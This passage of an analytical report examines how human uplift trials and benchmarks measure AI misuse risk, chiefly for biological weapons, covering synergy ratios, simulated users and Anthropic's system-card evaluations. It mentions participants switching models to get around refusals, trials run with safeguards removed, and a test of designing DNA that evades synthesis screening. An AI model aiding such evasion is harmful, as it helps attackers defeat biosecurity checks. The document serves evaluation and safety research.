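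All the results on written and multiple-choice questions come from the same ten people. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so a determined attacker might have worked harder. Some had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would lack.

### When a person scores below the model

The researchers also gave the tasks to models working alone.

| Test | Novices with AI | Model alone |
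|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

Someone who pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer would have matched that model's score on average. On the first two tests, the novices scored well below that.

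Part of the reason may be that participants did not know which model was best. About half of those with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who picked models at random and copied every answer would get only an average model's score. Participants may also have rejected correct answers. Over 80% tried to check what the models told them, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

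Deferring to a model helps only when the model is right more often than the person. In the Active Site trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, so greater trust could have made results worse. A model told the Los Alamos volunteers to press a red button, and they could see that there wasn't one. In a text-only benchmark, the same instruction might seem plausible, so an item about equipment should include a photograph of the equipment.

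People were poor at judging when an answer was right. When participants said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. AI improved their judgement somewhat but left them badly overconfident.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, novices with AI outscored the best model working alone. This is weak evidence that people added something of their own, because the study used only 18 questions, with one participant on each, and stopped collecting data early after some participants found the questions online. The models also answered from a simple prompt, while people had up to four hours and could search the web.

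If people using AI score lower than the model does alone, uplift could grow without any change in the model, as users learn which model to choose and when to trust it. This applies most clearly to tasks that someone can copy into a chat window. In a laboratory, attackers have to formulate the question themselves, so reaching the model's benchmark score may take skills they don't have.

### What participants did with the models

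The usage logs from the Active Site trial show how differently people use the same tools. Hong and colleagues report an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The logs show no image uploads for 40% of the AI group, but the true share who never uploaded one may be lower because Claude's records did not include uploaded files.

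People who used the models more were not clearly more successful. The researchers could test this only for cell culture, because too few participants succeeded at the later tasks. Heavier use was associated with somewhat higher odds of success, but the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The number of images a person uploaded made no clear difference either.

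Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more use brings more success. The interval includes a large benefit, so this is not strong evidence that use made no difference. People also chose how much to use the models, and someone whose cells kept dying would have had more reason to ask for help. To measure the effect of heavier use, a trial would have to assign it at random, for example by telling half the AI group to photograph their work every day and ask a model to check it.

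The AI group spent more time with the models than with any single website but, like the control group, rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group probably did not lose confidence in AI because they found the work harder. A benchmark that scores only written instructions would miss what participants valued in a video, such as seeing how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like.

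### The person, the model and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues use their three conditions (person alone, model alone, and person with model) to define a synergy ratio, which shows whether the combination beats both of its parts:

*S* = *HAI* / max(*H*, *AI*)

*HAI* is the person's performance with the model, *H* is the person's performance alone, and *AI* is the model's performance alone. The denominator is the higher of *H* and *AI*. In this invented example, the uplift ratio is the same for all three tasks, but the synergy ratio varies.

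| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 30% | 3 | 3 |

On task A, an automated benchmark would overstate what people currently achieve. On task B, it would predict their success rate correctly, perhaps because they simply pass on the model's answers. Task C is the most dangerous case for an evaluator who relies on benchmarks, because a model that scores 5% on its own looks harmless but triples people's success rate. This could happen if the model is good at one difficult part of the task and people can do the rest.

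A low synergy ratio therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with AI, while the average model scored 41.1%. The synergy ratio is about 1, so the novices may have added little to the models, but the uplift ratio is about 4, meaning that novices scored about four times as high with AI as without it.

The result also depends on which model the people are compared with. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 2.6 times as high as the average model but 1.3 times as high as the best one. If participants can use several models, the evaluator should report both comparisons. The model working alone should also have the same tools, time and number of attempts as the people. Otherwise, the synergy ratio will include the benefit of advantages such as a web search that the model was not allowed to make.

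The model-alone condition is difficult to run for physical work. A technician could approximate it by following the model's instructions exactly as written, without corrections, and reporting back what happened. If the technician succeeds and novices fail with the same instructions, the novices probably lack hand skills. If both fail, the instructions are the more likely problem.

### Matching the conditions to the threat model

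Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to specify in advance the conditions most likely to increase harmful uplift, and to vary them where possible. These include training with the model, extra tools, more computing time per answer, specialised versions of the model and the chance to learn through repeated use. The two biology studies made different choices about these conditions.

| Choice | Computer-based study | Active Site trial |
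|---|---|---|
| Biology skill | Little or no experience of complex experiments | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory practice |
| Skill with AI | Some had tested language models before | Four hours of general training |
| Time | 90 minutes to 13 hours per task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Models | Several at once | Any from three developers |
| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off |

Evaluation designers can choose participants' skill in the subject and their skill with AI separately. A threat model might describe someone who has never worked in a laboratory but uses AI agents every day. Recruiting people who are new to both would understate what that person could do. The Active Site training covered prompting and document analysis but used no examples from the study's tasks, so the study tested what novices could work out with general advice. An attacker who had spent months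 practising on similar problems might do better.

The interface determines how much of the work the person has to do. The agent in RAND's later cybersecurity test did steps that chatbot users had to do themselves. If the attacker could install such an agent, a trial of chatbots tests the wrong system. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that their trial does not estimate what people could do with additional tools or laboratory automation.

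The time participants are given can change the size of the uplift as well as the success rate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants submitted their best answer so far every 30 minutes. On most task sets, scores kept improving in the AI group but stayed largely flat in the control group, so a shorter study would have found less uplift. Recording answers at regular intervals also lets an evaluator get results for several time limits from a single trial.

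Access to several models can help people get around refusals. On the virology design exercise, two of the four models the researchers tested alone refused most or all of the prompts. Someone with only one of those two would have got little help, but someone with all four could have switched to another model. A developer usually wants to know what its own model adds, which requires comparing people who have the other models with people who have those models plus the new one.

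Whether to leave safeguards on depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. A trial with safeguards on estimates the uplift from the product people can use, while a trial with them off estimates what would happen if someone got around them or stole the model. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and the researchers conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. This goes further than the evidence, because the figure comes from an automated search for complaints in participants' written responses, and nobody compared models with and without safeguards. The same analysis recorded signs of a model refusing for 22% of participants in the control group, who weren't supposed to be using one.

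### Problems that practitioners have met

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run uplift studies. The researchers had approached 53 people. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the problems the interviewees describe may not be typical of developers' internal trials.

Several interviewees could not tell exactly which version of a model their participants were using. One was planning a cybersecurity study when an update made the chosen model refuse many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time, the trial still gives a fair comparison with the control group, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, differences between them are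 hard to interpret.

The practitioners propose that developers guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study and label each version clearly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the version. But participants in a long trial may then end up with an outdated model. The Active Site team chose to add new models as they appeared, which kept the trial closer to real use but means that its result can't be attributed to any single model.

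People in the control group may also secretly use AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it. If a fifth of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group, the control group's success rate rises to 14%. The measured difference would then be 16 percentage points instead of 20, and the uplift ratio would be 2.1 instead of 3.

To keep the control group from using AI, practitioners suggested monitoring participants, blocking AI websites, lending out restricted computers and keeping the groups apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, when people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers can then repeat the analysis without those people, but they may have broken the rules because they were struggling, in which case removing them would make the control group look more capable than it was. Bonuses for success make participants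 try as hard as an attacker might, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Users' skill with AI also changes. One interviewee expected that a complete beginner would show little uplift but might succeed on the same task after six months of learning to use AI. Another complained that studies don't distinguish between how well people perform with AI today and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. Trials measure current performance, but safety decisions often depend on how well people would perform later.

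Paskov and colleagues suggest handling differences in skill by testing participants' ability with AI during recruitment, giving everyone some training, balancing the groups by experience, or adjusting for experience in the analysis. These steps make the comparison fairer, but only the training changes what participants can do. To estimate future uplift, researchers could randomly assign part of the AI group to much longer training and measure how much their results improve.

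Participants know whether they have AI. Someone who expects it to help may persist longer, and someone without it may give up sooner. Researchers can keep graders from knowing who had AI, but they cannot give participants a convincing placebo. These expectations distort an estimate of the model's technical contribution, but they may not be a flaw in a study of how much AI would help real attackers, who will have expectations too.

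*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating results. Each claim should name the people, the task, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the alternative to AI access and the period. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the claim would read roughly like this: among ten novices from non-scientific backgrounds, access to several mid-2025 models raised average accuracy from 5% to 28%, compared with internet search alone, with up to 90 minutes per question. Claims about other people, models or tasks would need more evidence.

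### Putting the user into an automated test

Between trials, evaluators can represent the user in an automated test. None of the methods below fully replaces a person, and the designs are proposals except where published results are mentioned.

The simplest method is to use questions that novices have asked. An evaluator can write each item in two forms, one in an expert's words and one in the words of a trial participant at the same point in the task. Suppose a model answers 80% of the expert versions correctly and 50% of the novice versions. The 30-point gap estimates how much the novice wording lowers the model's accuracy. Several novices' versions of each item are better than one, because people leave out different details. If a model scores 75% on the clearest novice versions and 25% on the vaguest, its usefulness depends heavily on who is asking.

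An evaluator can also include the earlier conversation by replaying a transcript up to a chosen point and scoring a new model's next reply. This works well for one reply, because each message the model sees was written in response to the ones before it. It works badly for a whole conversation, because the person's later messages were replies to the old model. For example, if the old model told someone to press a red button, the person's next message may complain that there isn't one. That complaint would make no sense after a reply from a new model that had never mentioned a button.

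Transcripts also reflect how the participants chose to use AI. If they never sent photographs, a replay cannot show how much a new model would help someone who did. A benchmark built from the Active Site conversations would therefore represent how novices with a few hours of AI training used models in 2025. Evaluators could add a second version of each item in which the user supplies the photograph or detail that the participant left out.

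A multi-turn task lets the conversation change with the model's answers. The evaluator writes a short opening message and a list of facts to reveal only if the model asks for them. In the food dye example, the novice might begin by saying only that the readings look wrong, and share the photographs of the pipettes if the model asked about the equipment. A model would fail if it immediately guessed the cause, but could find the mistake by asking a useful question.

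This tests whether a model asks for the information it needs. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks reward confident, definitive answers and seldom test whether a model asks clarifying questions or expresses uncertainty. Clarifying questions matter for misuse because they let a model help a novice who doesn't know what to mention. Using a fixed list of facts to answer those questions keeps the scoring consistent, but the evaluator has to predict what models will ask. A model that asks for a reasonable detail that is not on the list may be penalised for being thorough.

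### Do simulated users behave like people?

An evaluator can have a second language model play the user. The simulated user is given a description to follow, such as "a novice with no laboratory experience", and talks to the model under test until it reaches an answer or gives up. Thousands of these conversations cost less than a small trial with human participants.

Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of evaluation. Automated benchmarks would screen for basic abilities, simulated users would help researchers improve a design quickly, and studies with real participants would inform decisions about releasing a system. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. Paskov and colleagues report similar advice from practitioners, who saw AI agents as useful for finding faults in a trial's tasks beforehand but not for producing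 its results.

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) supports this caution. In this randomised trial, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom received descriptions of medical problems and had to identify possible conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. They used either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

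People in that trial often left out symptoms and sometimes overlooked a correct suggestion in the model's reply. A simulated user tends to do neither, because it can repeat every detail in its instructions and process a long answer in full. It may also have learned the correct answer in training, and telling it to act like a novice does not remove that knowledge. The trial involved short conversations and models from 2024, so the gap between real and simulated users could be smaller for a motivated person who spends weeks on a task.

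Data from real conversations can make a simulated user more realistic. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their ChatBench conversations about exam questions. Training raised the correlation between the simulated and human results by more than 0.2 on questions the simulated user had not seen. This is a considerable improvement, but it first required a study with hundreds of people, and exam questions are much simpler than a laboratory project.

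To validate a simulated user for misuse evaluation, evaluators should compare its results with those of real users task by task, because a simulation could match the average success rate by failing tasks that people find easy and passing those they find hard. They should also check whether simulated users send as many messages as real users, omit the same kinds of detail and give up at similar points. The simulation should also be tested on a newer model than the one in its training data, because people may ask different questions when they get better answers.

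### Average users or skilled ones?

A simulation that perfectly reproduced the average participant could still be the wrong test, because a small group of very capable users may benefit from AI far more than average. Suppose the success rate on a task without AI is 5% for skilled and unskilled AI users alike. With AI, it rises to 40% for the one person in twenty who uses AI especially well and stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 6.75%, an uplift ratio of 1.35, although the ratio for skilled users is 8. In a trial with 77 people in each group, the expected number of successes would be about four without AI and about five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

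Vaccaro and colleagues consider the greatest uplift for determined attackers more relevant to safety than the average improvement for typical users. Skilled use can also spread, because once one person finds a reliable way to get a model through a difficult step, others may be able to copy the prompts or use the same software. Today's skilled users may therefore be a better guide to how average users will perform next year.

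Average results still matter for estimating how many people a model currently helps and for avoiding exaggeration. In most of the comparisons from the computer-based study, the best model did better on its own than the novices who had access to it, so an evaluator who assumed that everyone could get the best model's results would have overestimated what the novices achieved. This runs against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that testing a model alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse.

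To study skilled use, researchers should identify skilled users before a trial, for example with a separate test of how well people get useful answers from a model, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Picking out the best participants afterwards is a poor method because some of them will have done well by luck. If the two groups' success rates were 5% and 40%, the trial would need only about 23 skilled users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

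An automated test with the best available prompts and tools can provide a second estimate of skilled use. A person using the model can sometimes exceed that estimate by supplying an ability the model lacks, as in task C above. Evaluators should not assume the worst about every condition at once, because someone with unlimited time, several unrestricted models, specialised software and expert prompting may no longer resemble the lone novice in the threat model. If those resources are realistic, the description of the attacker should include them, and the control group should have the same time and the same software apart from the AI.

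## How do developers and government institutes combine benchmarks with human trials?

Most public information about developers' testing comes from system cards, which they publish when they release a model. Automated tests usually come first, then experts probe the model, and a trial with people may follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. It omits older work, such as OpenAI's 2024 study with 100 participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also cite a study by Meta and criticise the existing company studies for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

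Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI relied on benchmark comparisons. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, which suggests that attackers could already get similar help. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. It compared the models with experts, but nobody measured how much a less skilled person would gain from using them.

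For an early Gemini assessment, Google also asked specialists to judge whether the models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about CBRN weapons. Its later report on Gemini 3 Pro describes some tests without giving their results. The blogger thezvi criticises this omission in *Claude Opus 4.5* and finds the same fault in places in Anthropic's much longer card.

The UK's AI Security Institute has used question sets to decide where to investigate further, and it commissioned RAND's cybersecurity trial. A government body can test several developers' models in one trial, as RAND did. But the participants used models already on the market, so the results came too late to inform those models' release.

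### Anthropic's sequence of tests

Anthropic publishes enough detail for readers to follow its reasoning from test to decision. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, assesses the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

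Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. Experts and trial participants generally use an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, trained without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Human studies take longer than automated tests, so they have to start before the final version is ready. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated results to help choose the snapshot people would use.

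No benchmark score automatically leads to a human trial. Anthropic may skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. For each automated test, though, it publishes a score that it would consider notable.

| Automated test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
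| Virology Capabilities Test | At least the expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | All criteria met for one pathogen |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Mean above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Passed |
| Predicting whether altered viral shells assemble | Better than a standard protein model used alone | Passed |

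The first three tests relate to the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic does not claim to know whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed it, but treats the model as if it has and applies the matching safeguards. Because this decision is a precaution, high benchmark scores are enough to support it without a new trial.

The last two tests relate to CB-2, and the model passed both. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. It considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this judgement, so it also relied on evidence from people. Anthropic extended some biology safeguards anyway, as it had for the previous Mythos model.

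### The human evidence on Mythos 5.1

Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Biologists gave it a median rating of 2, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0, and no expert in any field gave it 4. The experts also found that its answers seldom contained new ideas, its plans were too optimistic, and it made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

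These observations are useful, but the disagreement in chemistry shows how much a rating can depend on the rater. Anthropic also suspects that these weaknesses are worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model, which would make the finished model look less capable than it is. The company acknowledges that this reduces its confidence.

The exercise closest to the definition of CB-2 compared specialists with generalists. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

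Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is evidence that the model can replace some specialist knowledge, which is what CB-2 is about. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to show how large that advantage is, and protecting a crop is an imperfect proxy for developing a weapon.

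Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but their opinion cannot replace a control group. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but the human results it reports for that model come from this exercise and from red-teaming by experts and non-experts.

In an automated test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and seemed saturated, meaning that models were scoring near its ceiling. Caution about simulated people is reasonable, but an inconclusive result is a reason to test with real participants, as far as ethics allow.

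Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, so the September evidence about people describes an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1.

### Anthropic's own uplift trials

In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes acquisition trials alongside automated tests and red-teaming. Based on all the evidence, the company could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released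 the model with them.

Anthropic later moved to a harder task. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Nobody carried out the protocols, and the company emphasises that even a perfect one would be difficult to execute.

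The April 2026 results for Mythos Preview include an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The 2026 control group had six people and the earlier one had 11. The mean score in 2026 was 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, and Anthropic reports that the protocols written with the model were significantly better. A trial with groups of 12 and six has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If that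 effect were half a standard deviation, each group would need about 105 people.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. An average is a poor measure for this purpose. If everyone made one critical failure, the average would be below 1.8 even though none of the protocols would work. If one of the 12 participants wrote a flawless protocol and the other 11 averaged 4.7 critical failures, the mean would still be 4.3 and would not reveal the most worrying participant. Anthropic avoids this second problem by also reporting the best protocol, which had two critical failures.

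In another 2026 trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have counted the result as notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but all ten participants had the model, so there was no direct comparison with people working without AI. The graders had to estimate what each participant could have done alone.

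### Why the ratios do not show a trend

People using Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, even though Mythos Preview had a lower uplift ratio. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives a ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5, while the scores for Mythos Preview give 0.64 / 0.37, or about 1.73. Comparing only the ratios might therefore mislead a reader about which model helped more.

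The control groups probably explain the contradiction. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the April card, gives 0.27 as the lowest control score in the chart. If the 2026 control group scored 0.37, the 0.27 belongs to the earlier control group. A ratio of 1.97 would then put the Opus 4.5 group at about 0.53. Both models would have added 26 or 27 percentage points, but the ratio fell because the second control group did better. Compared with the earlier control group, the Mythos Preview score would give a ratio of 2.4.

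The conditions also differed, as participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days, while those in the 2026 trial had three days. This may be one reason people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, although with ten people in each group the difference could also be chance.

Comparing the virology trials with the 2025 planning trial is even less meaningful because the tasks and rubrics differed, and a ratio of grades depends on the scale. If the 96-point virology rubric had 24 more points that everyone earned, the ratio would fall from 1.73 to 1.44.

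The intended baseline can also differ from the one in the trial. In April, Anthropic wrote that it measures uplift relative to tools available in 2023, when models were much less capable, but a control group recruited in 2026 uses the internet as it is that year.

Anthropic could follow the trend by keeping the task, rubric and time limit fixed and recruiting new participants, including a control group, for each model. It could also ask graders to re-mark some old protocols, mixed in with the new ones, to check that their standards had not changed.

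### A strong justification and a weak one

The RNA test is a good example of how to justify a task's difficulty. Solvers receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment, but are not told what the number measures. They have to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to develop gene therapies, has given this task since 2018 to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

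People were told to spend no more than two or three hours on the task, and models had two hours of tool use. Dyno graded both with the same rubric. The sequences were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic compared models with two scores from the qualified human participants, the 75th percentile and the best. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 75th percentile in both prediction and design, and in one of its eight runs it predicted the values better than the best person.

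The company later found that other measures, such as accuracy on the top 5% of sequences, separated recent models better. It reported these measures but kept its original marks on the original ones. This is good practice because changing the measure after seeing the results could change the conclusion.

The argument for the test's relevance is weaker. Anthropic argues that designing sequences is an early step on many routes to a biological weapon, and calls the test a necessary but insufficient indicator. No trial has shown that the difficulty of this step would stop the attackers in Anthropic's threat model, or that a model's help with it would still benefit them in the later steps. The human baseline also spans years in which the available software changed greatly. The test is therefore better evidence of expert-level ability than of uplift.

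The DNA-screening test has the opposite problem. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, so getting past this screening is clearly relevant to an attack. But Anthropic admits that the automatic scoring may reject valid designs and accept some that would not work biologically, so a score may understate or overstate a model's real ability. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that the results are not meaningful and plans to drop the test.

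Its thresholds have also changed. In April, "high concern" meant that a model could evade all the screening methods for at least one pathogen. By September, it meant meeting all five criteria for all ten pathogens with every method. The new definition is more logical in one respect, because any model that reaches high concern now also meets the conditions for low concern. But high concern is also much harder to reach, so the two cards' levels of concern are not directly comparable.

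These tests are scored differently. In the RNA test, graders compare answers with known values and with what qualified people achieved. The screening test uses a program as a proxy for biological function, and Anthropic doubts that the proxy is accurate. The realism of the screening task is therefore of limited use, because a good score may not mean that the solution works.

### Saturated tests and changing thresholds

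A good human baseline can stop being informative once models score well above it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the human average of 22.1% is meaningful because, as Anthropic points out, it comes from scientists answering questions in their own specialties. Opus 4.6 had already scored 48.3%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The test still shows that these models answer more questions correctly than specialists do, but beating the human average no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

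Small differences between models are also unreliable. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. The company does not consider the changes meaningful. A policy that responded to a difference of a few hundredths could therefore depend on how the test was programmed.

In April, Anthropic left out biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also dropped a set of computational biology tasks because of problems with their specifications and scoring. These omissions avoid presenting weak evidence as reassurance, but they leave outsiders fewer measurements to compare across models. Anthropic acknowledges that its judgements increasingly depend on subjective assessments. Zhang recounts that Anthropic had already warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to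 clearly rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold.

Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2. Under the April version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help attackers cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, because they make people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. Under the September version, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace scarce experts. This is clearer and closer to what the company had been trying to measure, but "not crossed" does not mean quite the same in September as it did in April.

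### What a reader needs to check a claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard discussed earlier, includes sample wording that specifies the attacker and the barrier that a test represents. A reader checking a human trial also needs details of the comparison. The table gives this information for the April 2026 virology trial.

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Participants | Biologists with doctorates and no weapons or biodefence background; the size of each group |
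| Resources | Internet only, or a named model; 16 hours of work |
| Assignment to groups | No description of the method |
| Grading | A 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, but not its contents |
| Whether graders knew who had AI | No description |
| Result that would cause concern | A mean below 1.8 critical failures |
| Interpretation | No complete protocol; a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out |

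Anthropic may have handled both steps well, but without more information, readers cannot tell whether assignment or grading created a difference between the groups. If the more experienced biologists got the model, they might have scored higher even without it. If graders knew who had used AI, they might have marked those protocols more generously or more harshly.

A claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last needs its own test. For non-significant results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the effect is within a range that researchers chose in advance to cover effects too small to matter. Anthropic's graders judged the catastrophic-scenario results consistent with those of earlier models, but a study with ten participants and no control group cannot rule out a moderate increase in uplift.

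Developers could safely publish most of the missing details. An attacker gains nothing from learning how a company assigned participants to groups, how widely their scores varied or whether it chose the threshold before seeing the results.

### Secrecy and independent review

Developers and institutes have good reasons to withhold other parts of a trial. The 18 critical failures in the virology rubric are mistakes that would ruin the procedure, so publishing the list would help attackers avoid them. Detailed results from the screening test could show which checks are easiest to evade. Participants' plans could be dangerous even if they contain errors, because an expert might be able to correct them.

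But readers then have to trust the developer, which has a commercial interest in releasing the model, on points that could change the conclusion. They cannot check whether each critical failure would really ruin the procedure, or whether the rubric penalises an unusual method that would work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, reasonably draws attention to Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations. However, reviewers who have only the public card cannot examine the underlying transcripts or grades. A test's history can also be hard to reconstruct. The review traces the RNA test to a card from May 2026, although Anthropic had already reported results from it in April.

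Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes host a secure preregistration system. Before collecting data, a developer would submit its task, rubric, sample size and threshold to a restricted archive, and independent specialists would review the methods. The public would not see the hazardous details, but authorised auditors could later check whether the developer had followed its plan. If the developer changed its definition of "high concern", the system would record the date and the reasons.

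Outside organisations already do some of this work. Deloitte graded the 2025 plans, and Dyno grades the RNA results. But grading answers is narrower than reviewing a whole evaluation, because a grader can apply a rubric consistently even if the task is irrelevant or the threshold is too high. A reviewer would need permission to question the task and the threshold, and to publish conclusions the developer dislikes.

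For controlled review, institutes would need secure systems for storing the protocols and biologists who could judge them, and every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. A slow review could also delay a release or finish after the model had changed. Institutes could reduce the delay by approving a standard task and rubric once, then checking only the changes for each new model. The developer could publish the group sizes, scores and methods, and the reviewers could publish a short statement on whether the confidential rubric and transcripts supported the developer's conclusion.
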